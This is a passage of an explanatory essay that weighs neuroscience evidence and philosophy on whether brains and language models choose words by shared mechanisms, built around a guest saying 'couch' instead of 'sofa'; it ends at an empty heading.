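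The heads' output predicted brain activity about as well as the full embeddings did, and better than grammatical labels in most language areas. Heads that drew on words further back tended to match areas in the prefrontal cortex and the left anterior temporal lobe. This pattern broke down when the researchers shuffled the outputs among the heads of each layer, so it depended on how BERT had learned to divide its computations among them. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not disrupt activity in listeners' brains to test whether computations similar to BERT's failed.

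### Word meanings in the hippocampus

fMRI and electrodes on the cortex both pool the signals of many cells, so neither can show whether a single cell represents one word or helps represent many. A group at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University has recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory.

Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and the combined activity of many cells carried a word's meaning. Yan and Hayden (2026) also describe hippocampal neurons that respond to many unrelated words. If a cell fires at "couch" and also at words that have nothing to do with furniture, a researcher cannot tell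 from its firing alone which word the person heard. A single unit in a language model often responds to unrelated words too.

Franch and colleagues also compared distances between words in the brain with those in language models. Two words are close in a model if their embeddings are similar, and close in the brain if they produce similar patterns across the recorded neurons. Words that were farther apart in BERT's contextual embeddings tended to be farther apart in the brain. With the static embeddings of Word2Vec, an older model, words that were farther apart tended to be closer in the brain.

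Words with very similar meanings were an exception. The closer two of these words were in BERT, the further apart they were in the hippocampus. Franch and colleagues think that the brain exaggerates small differences so that noise does not make it confuse similar words. If so, near-synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" may be easier to tell apart in these cells than their meanings would suggest. The finding comes from a conference abstract about listening, so it doesn't show whether the same cells behave this way when a speaker chooses between such words.

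In *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, a 2025 preprint, Katlowitz and colleagues reported that a neuron's response to a word in context was close to a weighted sum of its standard response to that word and its responses to the surrounding words. Attention heads also form weighted sums, and the influence of earlier words on the neurons corresponded to the weights in a language model. Nastase (2026), in *Open reviews*, called this "a neat collection of findings" and praised the analyses, though he is a leading advocate of the shared-principles view.

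Another preprint, Katlowitz (2025), reports that hippocampal neurons continued to process meaning and make predictions in patients under general anaesthesia. If the result holds up, such prediction does not require consciousness. Finding it in the guest's brain would then be poor evidence that she had considered which word to use.

Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages* describes a study from this group, published in *Cell* in 2026. Researchers recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four patients fully bilingual in English and Spanish as they listened to stories, read phrases aloud and talked freely in both languages. Most neurons responded differently to a word and its translation, but the distances between meanings were much the same across the two languages.

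A made-up case with two neurons shows how both can be true. Suppose that they fire at these rates:

| Meaning | English word (neuron A, neuron B) | Spanish word (neuron A, neuron B) |
|---|---|---|
| earth / tierra | 6, 2 | 2, 6 |
| moon / luna | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| spoon / cuchara | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |

The distances between words show that "earth" and "tierra" are related, even though Neuron A fires strongly at the first and weakly at the second. "Earth" is 1 unit from "moon" and about 5.8 from "spoon", and the distances between the corresponding Spanish words are identical. The researchers call this a shared semantic geometry, and they found a similar one in a version of BERT trained on many languages.

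A few neurons did respond alike to a word and its translation. The preprint, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, called them "putative translation neurons", but the university's account emphasizes that the brain does not seem to rely on them. Four patients with epilepsy are a small basis for a general claim about bilingual brains, but a study with a different method and pair of languages had a compatible result. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarizes this fMRI study of people who read stories in English and Chinese. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way in both languages, with finer differences. Zada (2025) proposes that a shared geometry also connects speakers of different languages.

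A bilingual speaker can use "earth" or "tierra" for the same meaning, much as the guest can use "couch" or "sofa". A map of meanings common to both words therefore doesn't explain why the speaker chooses one over the other.

### What the theory claims about mechanism

Nastase and colleagues combine these findings into a theory with two principles. The first is that brains and language models represent all of language, from sounds to grammar and meaning, as patterns of activity across large populations of simple units. The second is that both learn the patterns of language from use in context, without first extracting a set of rules. For example, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" or "he drove her insane", but not "he drove her sad", although "he made her sad" is fine. According to the theory, speakers pick up this convention as a language model does and extend it to new sentences that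 resemble ones they know, rather than following the kind of rule a linguist might look for.

Nastase and colleagues write that a successful encoding model shows that some features of the language are present in both the embeddings and the brain activity, but does not, on its own, show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. Critics doubt that it shows even as much as the theory needs. Nastase and colleagues argue that the brain and the language model have arrived at a similar format for representing language. The two systems could still process language differently, just as two computer programs can store a picture in the same format and edit it in different ways. The paper's conclusion is worded more boldly, attributing the success of language models to "the same computational principles that govern biological brains".

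They also list differences that any account of a shared mechanism would have to address. A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train recent GPT models. A transformer keeps thousands of earlier tokens unchanged, while a listener has to condense what she hears before the next words arrive. Real neurons are far more varied than artificial units and do not appear to learn by the same procedure. Children learn to speak by acting on the people around them, for example to get attention or food, whereas a model in training passively receives text.

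If the theory is right, a word choice may have more causes than people expect. Nastase and colleagues discuss the choice between "gave the book to her" and "gave her the book", which depends on the verb, the length of each phrase, whether the receiver is a person, and what the speakers have just been talking about. These factors act together, and none of them predicts the choice alone. The choice between "couch" and "sofa" could be similar, with the host's word, the guest's upbringing and the rest of the sentence each making one option slightly more likely. The guest's explanation, "that's what you called it", could then be true but name only one of several influences.

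## The view that predicting brain activity does not show a shared mechanism

The theory that brains and language models process language in similar ways depends heavily on encoding models, which predict a listener's brain activity from a language model's embeddings. Sceptics accept that many of these predictions succeed, but point out that the listener and the language model received the same sentences. If both respond to sentence length or word meanings, their responses will correlate even if they process the sentences in completely different ways.

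For example, the readings of a mercury thermometer and an electronic one correlate almost perfectly over a year, although one depends on a liquid that expands and the other on a material whose electrical resistance changes. Both respond to the same air temperature, so someone could predict either reading from the other to within a fraction of a degree without learning how either instrument works.

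### The step from prediction to mechanism

In its simplest form, the inference that sceptics reject has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a language model and the brain used the same mechanism, the model's embeddings would predict brain activity.
2. The model's embeddings predict brain activity.
3. Therefore, the model and the brain use the same mechanism.

The conclusion does not follow, because something else could make the second premise true. Few scientists would defend the inference in this form. A more reasonable version treats a shared mechanism as the best explanation of a high brain score (how well embeddings predict activity that played no part in the fitting). How far the score supports that explanation depends on a ratio:

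P(high score | same mechanism) / P(high score | different mechanisms, same sentences)

Suppose a high score has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanisms are the same and 0.3 if they differ. A high score then triples the odds of a shared mechanism. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the odds do not change. The sceptics' experiments try to show that different mechanisms would produce high scores more often than people assumed. They do not show that the mechanisms differ, because a score that is equally likely either way is not evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

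*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed standard for a successful match between a language model and the brain. Neuroscientists already had an account of the stages in which the brain processes an image, so they could check a vision network's layers against it. They know much less about the stages of language processing.

A similar dispute has arisen over reasoning. Across seven tasks, researchers found that the number of tokens a model generated while working on a problem predicted how long people took to solve it, and they concluded that models and people were closely aligned. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that this conclusion assumes a causal link that the correlation does not establish. A hard problem may take both people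 and models longer even if they solve it in different ways.

### Leakage between neighbouring moments

An encoding model's score is misleading if the test data resemble the training data for reasons unrelated to language. This is likely with brain recordings because they change slowly, so two fMRI images taken seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading.

In their founding study, Schrimpf and colleagues assigned moments to the fitting and test sets at random. One of their datasets came from people who read passages of three or four sentences. A random split could put the second and fourth sentences of a passage in the fitting set and the third in the test set. An equation could then roughly predict brain activity for the third sentence simply by giving an answer close to the activity for the other two.

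Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured this effect with features that contained no language and recorded only which moments were close together. They gave each moment a row in a table, with a 1 in its own column and 0 in the others. They then blurred the values so that neighbouring moments in the same passage had overlapping values.

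With random splits, this table predicted the fMRI data better than GPT-2 XL did. It accounted for about 82 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one reading experiment and 63 per cent in another. In a third dataset, from people listening to stories, the table explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL.

Feghhi and colleagues then kept each passage whole, so that all of its sentences were in either the fitting set or the test set. The blurred table was now useless, because a new passage shares no columns with the old ones. GPT-2 XL's pattern of scores across its layers also nearly reversed, with the middle layers now scoring best instead of the early and late ones. The correlation between the patterns from random splits and whole passages was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A researcher who used random splits to find the layers most like the brain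 would probably have chosen the wrong ones.

The same group tested more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). With proper splits, GPT-2 XL still did better than the blurred table in all three datasets, so leakage cannot explain all of its performance. But left-to-right transformers like GPT-2, which Schrimpf and colleagues had found to be the most brain-like, no longer consistently beat recurrent networks or networks that use the words on both sides. Contextual models still beat static word embeddings in every dataset, as expected on the shared-principles view.

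Nastase, a supporter of that view, reviewed an earlier version of this work. He accepted that random splits were a mistake, but said the affected results came from "a particular thread of papers". Hadidi and colleagues agree that most studies in the field avoid the mistake. Hong and colleagues' podcast study also avoids it, so its finding that larger models fit the brain better does not depend on random splits.

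### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Splitting the data properly doesn't rule out simple explanations. Feghhi and colleagues also tested how well a few basic features of a sentence could predict the fMRI responses of people reading passages. They started with the sentence's length and its position in the passage, then added more complex features. The table gives the share of variance each combination explained, with whole passages kept together in the split and no correction for noise.

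| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| The above, plus static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| The above, plus word senses and grammar | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| The above, plus GPT-2 XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

These shares are all small. GPT-2 XL explained between 3 and 4 per cent of the variance. In the second experiment, length, position and static embeddings together did better than GPT-2 XL. In a more detailed analysis, which chose the best combination for each voxel, these three accounted for 81 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second.

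In the founding study, Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained models, whose parameters were random, still predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer's design might make its computations brain-like even before training. Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for 98 per cent of the untrained model's success in one experiment and all of it in the other. They had represented each sentence by adding up the numbers for all its tokens. One step inside the network makes these numbers positive on average, so the total grows with the length of the sentence. The network also adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, which makes the numbers for sentences at the same point in different passages more similar.

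Because static embeddings carry information about what words mean, much of the match between GPT-2 XL and the brain may concern word meaning. Such a match would be a real connection with language, not a technical error, but it requires only that both systems distinguish "couch" from "piano", not that they combine words in the same way.

A word's position in its sentence may also be relevant to language. In the third of Schrimpf's datasets, patients with electrodes on the cortex read sentences of eight words, and word position accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained. However, activity in these recordings changes systematically over the course of a sentence, probably because readers are putting its meaning together. Removing everything related to position may therefore remove some of the activity that reflects this process. Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not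 study datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features might add more.

### Activity before a word begins

Goldstein's team found that brain activity carried information about a word before the listener heard it, and took this as a sign that the brain was predicting the word. But a listener who predicts nothing could produce the same result, as an invented example shows.

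Suppose a listener hears 100 phrases, each made of an adjective and a noun. Just before the noun begins, an electrode still records her response to the adjective, which is +1 for "leather" and −1 for "wooden".

| Adjective | Activity just before the noun | Phrases ending in "couch" | Phrases ending in "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| leather | +1 | 40 | 10 |
| wooden | −1 | 10 | 40 |

A researcher codes the noun as a single number x, +1 for "couch" and −1 for "chair". The researcher uses x to predict y, the activity before the noun. With no penalty, the best weight is Σxy / Σx². The product xy is 1 in 80 phrases and −1 in 20, so the weight is (80 − 20) / 100, or 0.6. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is also 0.6.

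So the embedding of "couch" predicts brain activity from before "couch" was heard, in a listener who had no idea which noun was coming. The equation in effect works backwards. Since "couch" usually follows "leather", a listener who hears "couch" was probably responding to "leather" a moment earlier.

Goldstein's team also found a stronger early signal for predictable words, and the example reproduces this. If each adjective appears with its usual noun in a share p of the phrases, the correlation is 2p − 1. It is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and 0 when p is 0.5, where the adjective gives no information about the noun.

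Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, looked for this effect in real speech. They first reproduced both of the Goldstein team's results in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the stories, which cannot predict anything. The embedding of the next word still predicted the sound before it, and predicted it better when the word was predictable. The same happened when they replaced the brain recordings with static embeddings of the words being spoken, and when they used the Goldstein team's own podcast.

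Schönmann and colleagues found that removing information about the previous word from each embedding, as Goldstein's team had done, was not enough. The removal changes the embedding of "couch" but not the recording, and the altered embedding still distinguishes "couch" from other words. The equation can therefore relearn which sounds or brain responses usually come before "couch". For example, nouns often follow "the", which speakers tend to say quickly and quietly, so a noun's embedding could help predict a quiet moment just before the noun.

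In a second set of MEG recordings, 27 people heard computer-generated speech designed to reduce how much neighbouring words affect each other's sound. The advantage for predictable words disappeared from both the sound before each word and the brain recordings.

Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that people predict words. Many experiments have found that unexpected words take longer to read and produce different brain responses after they appear, and the new analysis does not affect those results. But it may weaken another of the Goldstein team's findings, that brain activity before "rainforest" fitted the word GPT-2 had predicted, "ocean", better than it fitted "rainforest". GPT-2 predicted "ocean" from the preceding words, so the embedding of "ocean" probably carries more information than that of "rainforest" about those words, and therefore about the brain's response to them.

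Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used the same Sherlock Holmes recordings as well as the podcast recordings, and came to a partly different conclusion. They removed information about the previous eight words from each embedding and found that the early signal hardly changed, which they took as evidence that links between neighbouring words were not responsible for it. But Schönmann and colleagues' objection applies too, because the recordings still contained the brain's responses to those words. Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to remove every such link from natural speech.

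In their more important test, they checked whether the signal before a word resembled the response to the word itself. They fitted an equation to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when embeddings predicted it best, and applied the equation to earlier moments. It worked only for a short time before the word, so this overlap could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. Some overlap is expected anyway, because MEG signals at nearby moments resemble one another. When the researchers removed the part of the early activity that the later activity could predict, the overlap vanished but most of the early signal remained.

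Adding the next word's embedding to the equation improved its predictions only after the listener had heard that word, whereas adding those of earlier words helped throughout. Azizpour and colleagues concluded that the listeners' brains were holding on to past words rather than producing the response to the next word in advance.

In its published assessment of the Azizpour study, *eLife* called the evidence for the study's main conclusion incomplete. Like Nastase and colleagues, it raised the possibility that the brain represents a word differently before and after the word arrives. The mismatch counts against an early copy of the response to "couch", but the brain could still be making some other kind of prediction. The early signal alone doesn't show that it is, since a sound recording can produce a similar result.

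### Layers, surprisal and compression

If the brain and a model share a computation, that computation should help explain why some of the model's layers predict brain activity better than others. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested two candidate computations with fMRI recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French.

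Yang and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the brain scores, prediction and compression. They measured prediction by surprisal, and compression by how many independent directions are needed to describe a layer's embeddings, with fewer directions indicating more compression. If either process explained the scores, its measure should have followed their pattern across the layers, but neither measure did. Yang and colleagues note that both processes could still take place in brains and models without being the reason for the scores.

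The embeddings predicted activity in largely the same regions in all three languages, and these regions changed little from layer to layer. Contextual embeddings did not consistently predict activity better than static ones, which differs from the results of Hadidi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues suspect that brain scores mostly reflect information about words that persists across layers.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports evidence against this view. It compares the order of a model's layers with the order in time in which they best match brain activity. Models whose layers followed the brain's time course more closely also tended to predict its activity better, with a correlation of 0.54. However, both measures rose with model size and the amount of context the model received, so size and context could have improved each separately.

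The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. Yang and colleagues used fMRI, which is too slow to follow the processing of a single word. Their results count against a match between layers and brain regions, but provide little evidence on whether layers match moments in time.

### Asking more of a model than a good score

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes that a model should have to pass four tests before anyone describes it as aligned with the brain:

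- Its embeddings must predict brain activity better than controls, such as random features that change equally slowly or the model's own features shifted in time.
- Its pattern of scores across different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern that another brain recording produces.
- Removing one kind of information from the model must harm its predictions of the activity thought to depend on that information.
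- Its scores must come reasonably close to the level of agreement between brain recordings.

Work on vision gives some support to testing models on patterns across the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that these patterns are very stable from person to person. Models that predict a single region equally well can differ sharply in how well they reproduce the patterns.

None of the models passed any of Jia's four tests. The models improved on a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons with controls, but in none of these did they also beat the strictest control. To check that the tests could be passed, Jia ran them on simulated data with a known signal, which passed all four. In one dataset, brain recordings used in place of a model also passed the test of patterns in all nine summaries.

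In the podcast dataset, however, brain recordings passed in none of the nine, so a model's failure there means little. The negative result is also limited because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation before any controls, which suggests that the features Jia used predicted little. In addition, 378 of the comparisons came from a single MEG dataset. Jia's study is better evidence that weak scores are easy to over-interpret than that the stronger results of other studies would fail the same tests.

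### Replies that change the sentences or the model

Some defenders have tested models on more than a fixed set of sentences. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted an encoding model based on GPT-2 XL to fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. The new sentences had the expected effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

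Leakage between neighbouring moments cannot explain the experiment's success with new sentences and new people. But the experiment changed only what people read, not how their brains processed it. The strength of the brain's response depended a good deal on how surprising and well formed a sentence was. A system could detect both properties by a process quite unlike the brain's and still choose the right sentences, just as someone could use an electronic thermometer to find water that will raise the mercury in a glass one.

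Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, studied what happens to a language model when training makes it worse at predicting brain activity but not at predicting words. They used a small version of GPT-2, a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, and BERT, with fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

Merlin and Toneva trained an extra part of the network to predict the fMRI data from the model's embeddings, while adjusting the rest of the model to make that prediction harder. They continued ordinary training on the text at the same time to preserve the model's command of language. To control for any damage that the procedure itself might cause, they trained other models in the same way but shuffled the fMRI images so that they no longer matched the text.

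Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and discourse. Models that predicted brain activity poorly did worse overall, most clearly on grammar and meaning. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had reduced the model's brain score less. They compared only participants for whom the training had worked, which for BERT with *Harry Potter* meant six of the eight.

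This result is good evidence against the view that brain scores reflect only slow signals or accidents of timing. If they did, removing the relevant information should not have made the models worse at grammar. The result is weaker evidence against the main sceptical argument. If the brain and the model both represent what words mean but use the information differently, training the model to predict the brain badly would still remove some of its information about meaning, and it would do worse on tests that need this information. The result is therefore to be expected whether or not the two share a mechanism.

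Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better, and the models improved in every area of language tested. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, found no such benefit for grammar. Rahbar trained Pythia models to arrange sentences in the same way as the fMRI responses to them. The score, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, rose from about 0.10 to 0.34, but training on targets that no longer corresponded to the brain responses still raised it to as much as 0.31. So most of the apparent improvement did not depend on the brain data matching the sentences. The two studies used different models, recordings and tests of grammar, which may explain why they disagree.

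Another reply addresses the worry that embeddings contain thousands of numbers and so can fit almost anything. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026), correlations between models and fMRI responses remained with fewer dimensions. They also remained under other measures of similarity, and appeared only for models trained on human language. The correlations are therefore unlikely to be a purely mathematical accident. But sceptics would expect the same result, because a model has to learn human language before it can track the properties of human sentences.

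Researchers can also examine what produces a prediction score. *Back to the Feature* argues that a single number hides this, and examines which dimensions of the embeddings contribute to predictions of activity on the cortex. A related approach breaks embeddings into sparse features, each active for only a few kinds of text, which people can often label with a topic or a grammatical role. An encoding model built from such features could show whether a region's response to "couch" is related to furniture, the end of a sentence or something else. This would show which information the brain and the language model share, but not whether they use it in the same way.

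A stronger test of a shared mechanism would interfere with both the model and the brain. Researchers could disable the attention heads that connect a verb with its object, disrupt the activity in a listener's brain that those heads predict best, and compare the resulting mistakes. Disrupting the brain activity would be the hard part, and researchers could attempt it with electrodes in only a few patients.

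## The view that reasons belong to speakers and not to neurons

Some philosophers think that even if experiments of this kind one day gave researchers a complete account of how the guest produced "couch", her host would still not know why she said it. When he asks "Why did you say that?", he wants her reason, and they doubt that any description of firing neurons could supply it. Other philosophers reply that a consideration was her reason only if it caused her to speak, so what happened in her brain matters.

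The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes two kinds of reason. A normative reason favours an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. A motivating reason is one that the agent takes to favour the action and that guides her. If a host secretly hates the word "sofa", that is a normative reason for a guest to say "couch", but it can't motivate a guest who doesn't know about it. The complaint about word choice concerns motivating reasons.

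### Reasons, causes and the question "Why?"

Ludwig Wittgenstein contrasted reasons with causes in the *Blue Book*, notes that he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. He thought that a claim about a cause is a hypothesis, which people support by observing similar cases. Someone who suspects that wine makes the guest talk faster would have to listen to her on many evenings, with and without wine. But she can tell her host "I said it because you did" without having studied herself. By the middle of the century, many philosophers had concluded that reasons could not be causes.

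Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), pointed out that people know some causes just as directly. A woman who gasps when a snake hisses doesn't need to compare occasions to know that the hiss made her gasp, yet she did not gasp for a reason. Anscombe called this "mental causality". So even if a speaker knows immediately what prompted a word, she may not have had a reason for it. Anscombe thought that people tend to call something a cause when an action is merely a response to it, and a reason when the agent dwells on its significance. In many cases she saw no point in insisting on either word.

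In her account, intentional actions are those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing or knew of it only by observing herself. An action is intentional only under a description. Oedipus struck a single blow that was intentional under the description "striking a man" but not under "striking his father".

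The guest intentionally told her host where she had slept, but it doesn't follow that she intentionally said "couch" rather than "sofa". If he asks why she chose the word and she answers, "Did I say 'couch'?", his question does not apply to her action under that description. If she answers, "No particular reason", it does apply. Anscombe compared that reply to saying "None" when asked how much money you have in your pocket.

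### Persons, brains and parts of brains

Dennett, whose levels of explanation Zerilli and colleagues borrowed, had drawn a simpler distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explanations at the personal level appeal to what a person believes, wants or can do, while those at the subpersonal level appeal to parts of her cognitive system. "She was being polite" is a personal explanation of the guest's word, and "Her host's word was still active in her memory for sounds" is a subpersonal one.

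Psychologists often reach the subpersonal level by dividing an ability into simpler ones. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, for example, divided working memory into a store that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles images and spatial movement, and a component that coordinates the two. Each part does less than the person does. If researchers keep dividing, they should eventually reach parts simple enough to describe as neurons firing.

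The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the language in which scientists often give such explanations. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accused neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what only the whole can have or do. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of their targets: Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), Bennett and Hacker compare the brain to an aeroplane's engines. Flying is an entirely mechanical process, but it is still the aeroplane that flies, not its engines. By the same argument, it was the guest who chose "couch", and her frontal lobe cannot have had a reason for the choice because it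 did not choose anything.

They would also object to the idea that a decoder reads a word the brain has written in a code. A code needs a convention between its writers and readers, and there is no such convention for neurons. Scientists can infer facts about the past from a tree's rings even though nobody encoded those facts there.

In his 2007 reply, Dennett agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense, but thought that some parts do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", enough like them to justify stretching the words. Just as a small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor while knowing little about what doctors are, he argued, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child's beliefs show in her behaviour. If she sees a cat run under the sofa, she toddles over and looks for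 it. No part of her brain can go and look, or seem puzzled when the cat is not there.

According to Bennett and Hacker, John Searle replied that the brain is not a part of the person, since it is a part of her body, and that consciousness is a property of the brain. He also accused them of confusing the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. Other people may learn from someone's behaviour that she is in pain, but the pain does not consist in the behaviour. Bennett and Hacker accept this distinction and deny confusing the two. They maintain that it only makes sense to ascribe pain, or its absence, to the kind of creature that could show pain.

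Searle feared that their view would make central research questions in neuroscience meaningless. They answered that scientists could go on studying the neural processes involved in seeing, as long as they said that the animal, not its brain, sees. Similarly, a scientist who had written that her brain chose "couch" could write instead that she chose it and that certain processes took place in her brain when she did. The part-whole objection makes clear whose reason it is, but it leaves open that facts about her brain could help someone find out what the reason was.

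### Davidson on the reason a speaker acted on

Suppose the guest had two good reasons for saying "couch". It was polite, because her host had used the word, and she wanted to sound informal and thought "couch" the more informal word. She was aware of both reasons, but only politeness moved her. Since either reason makes her choice sensible, it is hard to see what makes it true that she spoke out of politeness, unless we appeal to causes.

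Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes her to act. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains that such a reason combines an attitude in favour of actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. The guest might have many such pairs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference between the reasons she had and the reason she acted on.

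Davidson also answered the *Blue Book* argument. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) describes the argument's main premise as the claim that causal relations depend on laws, which people learn by induction. Davidson accepted that a law lies behind every case of causation, but denied that anyone has to know the law to know that one event caused another. Someone who sees a ball break a window knows what broke it without knowing the physics of glass, and the guest could know in a similar way that politeness moved her.

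*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson's argument with demolishing the earlier consensus, so thoroughly that philosophers now often regard the causal view as obvious. His opponents can try to explain the difference between the guest's two reasons without appealing to causes, for example by what she would have said in other circumstances. But if her word would have changed with her host's word but not with the formality of the occasion, that is the kind of evidence from which people infer a cause.

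But a wish can cause a word without being the speaker's reason for choosing it. Suppose that the wish to sound informal made her so nervous that she blurted out the first word that came to mind, which was "couch". Her wish caused the word, and the word satisfied the wish, but she did not choose it for that reason. To be her reason, the wish has to cause the word in the right way. In 1963 Davidson looked forward to a statement of conditions that would guarantee that an action was intentional. By 1973 he had concluded that nobody could analyse the freedom to act without using the notion of intention. So a researcher who had traced every cause of the word would still need a way to tell which causes were reasons.

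### From firing to reasons

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued that every mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself a physical event, but that no strict law connects events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms. He therefore thought that even if the guest's reason is a cause, and the immediate causes of her speech are events in her brain, researchers could not translate the firing of her neurons exactly into reasons.

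His argument rests on how people ascribe attitudes to one another. Suppose someone tries to define a man's belief that there is life on Mars without using any mental terms, perhaps as his saying "Yes" whenever anyone asks him. His answer shows the belief only if he understands English, has understood the question and means to answer it, and each of these conditions brings in another mental state. People make sense of one attitude by fitting it together with a person's other attitudes and actions, on the assumption that the person is largely rational, whereas physicists do not adjust their descriptions to fit a standard of rationality.

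A firing pattern might accompany the guest's wish to be polite on a hundred occasions, then appear again just before she mocks her host's furniture and vocabulary. An observer would have good grounds to say that she did not want to be polite this time, despite the pattern. Davidson thought that the possibility of such revisions prevents any law linking firing patterns to wishes from being exact. He admitted that nothing he said on the matter amounted to a proof.

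Davidson did allow rough generalisations. If one kind of mental event has usually accompanied one kind of physical event, that is often a good reason to expect it to do so again. A decoder that correctly identified the guest's motive nine times in ten would therefore not refute him. Meteorologists also explain storms quite well without strict laws about them.

Multiple realisation is a separate obstacle. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that the same mental state can take different physical forms, much as the same program can run on different hardware. The wish to be polite, R, might correspond to one pattern in the guest, another in her husband and a third in the guest ten years later. The translation rule would then be a list:

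R if and only if P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

Davidson accepted that a true list of this kind might exist. It would be little help with a new speaker whose pattern was not yet on it, but that limit would not stop researchers from fitting a decoder to one person over a short period.

To fit the decoder, the researchers would still need examples of the guest acting from politeness. They could identify these only from what she said and did, so the decoder could hardly be better founded than the ordinary judgements they used to build it. It might later correct a few of those judgements, as a thermometer can correct someone's impression that a room is warm.

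Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, defends a position close to Dennett's original one, which she thinks he later abandoned. She accepts that mental states have effects, but argues that this kind of causation is visible only at the personal level. If she is right, "she wanted to be polite" can causally explain the guest's word even though nobody can replace it with a description of the guest's neurons.

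### Contrasts and levels

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For the choice of "couch" over "sofa", the host's earlier use of "couch" meets this condition if he did not also say "sofa". The furniture she slept on does not, since either word fits it.

A reason for choosing "couch" rather than "sofa" must favour "couch" over "sofa". The guest may therefore have had a reason for telling her host where she slept but no reason for preferring "couch", even if something caused her to use that word instead of "sofa".

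In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which researchers can explain a system that processes information. The table applies them to word choice.

| Level | What it covers | Speaker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The task, and why a solution suits it | Finding a word that will convey her meaning to her listener | Giving a probability to every possible next token |
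| Algorithmic | The representations and the steps | Activating candidate words, selecting one, retrieving its sound | Embeddings, and the procedures that the layers have learned |
| Implementational | The physical machinery | Neurons and their connections | Chips that carry out arithmetic |

In Marr's example of a cash register, the computational level explains why the register adds prices, which is that customers should pay the same total in whatever order the cashier enters their purchases. This is the purpose of the calculation in general. A corresponding explanation of speech might be that speakers need words their listeners will understand, but "couch" and "sofa" meet that need equally well. Marr's levels are different ways to explain the process that produced the word, and none of them is specifically for the speaker's reason.

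### Four answers about "couch"

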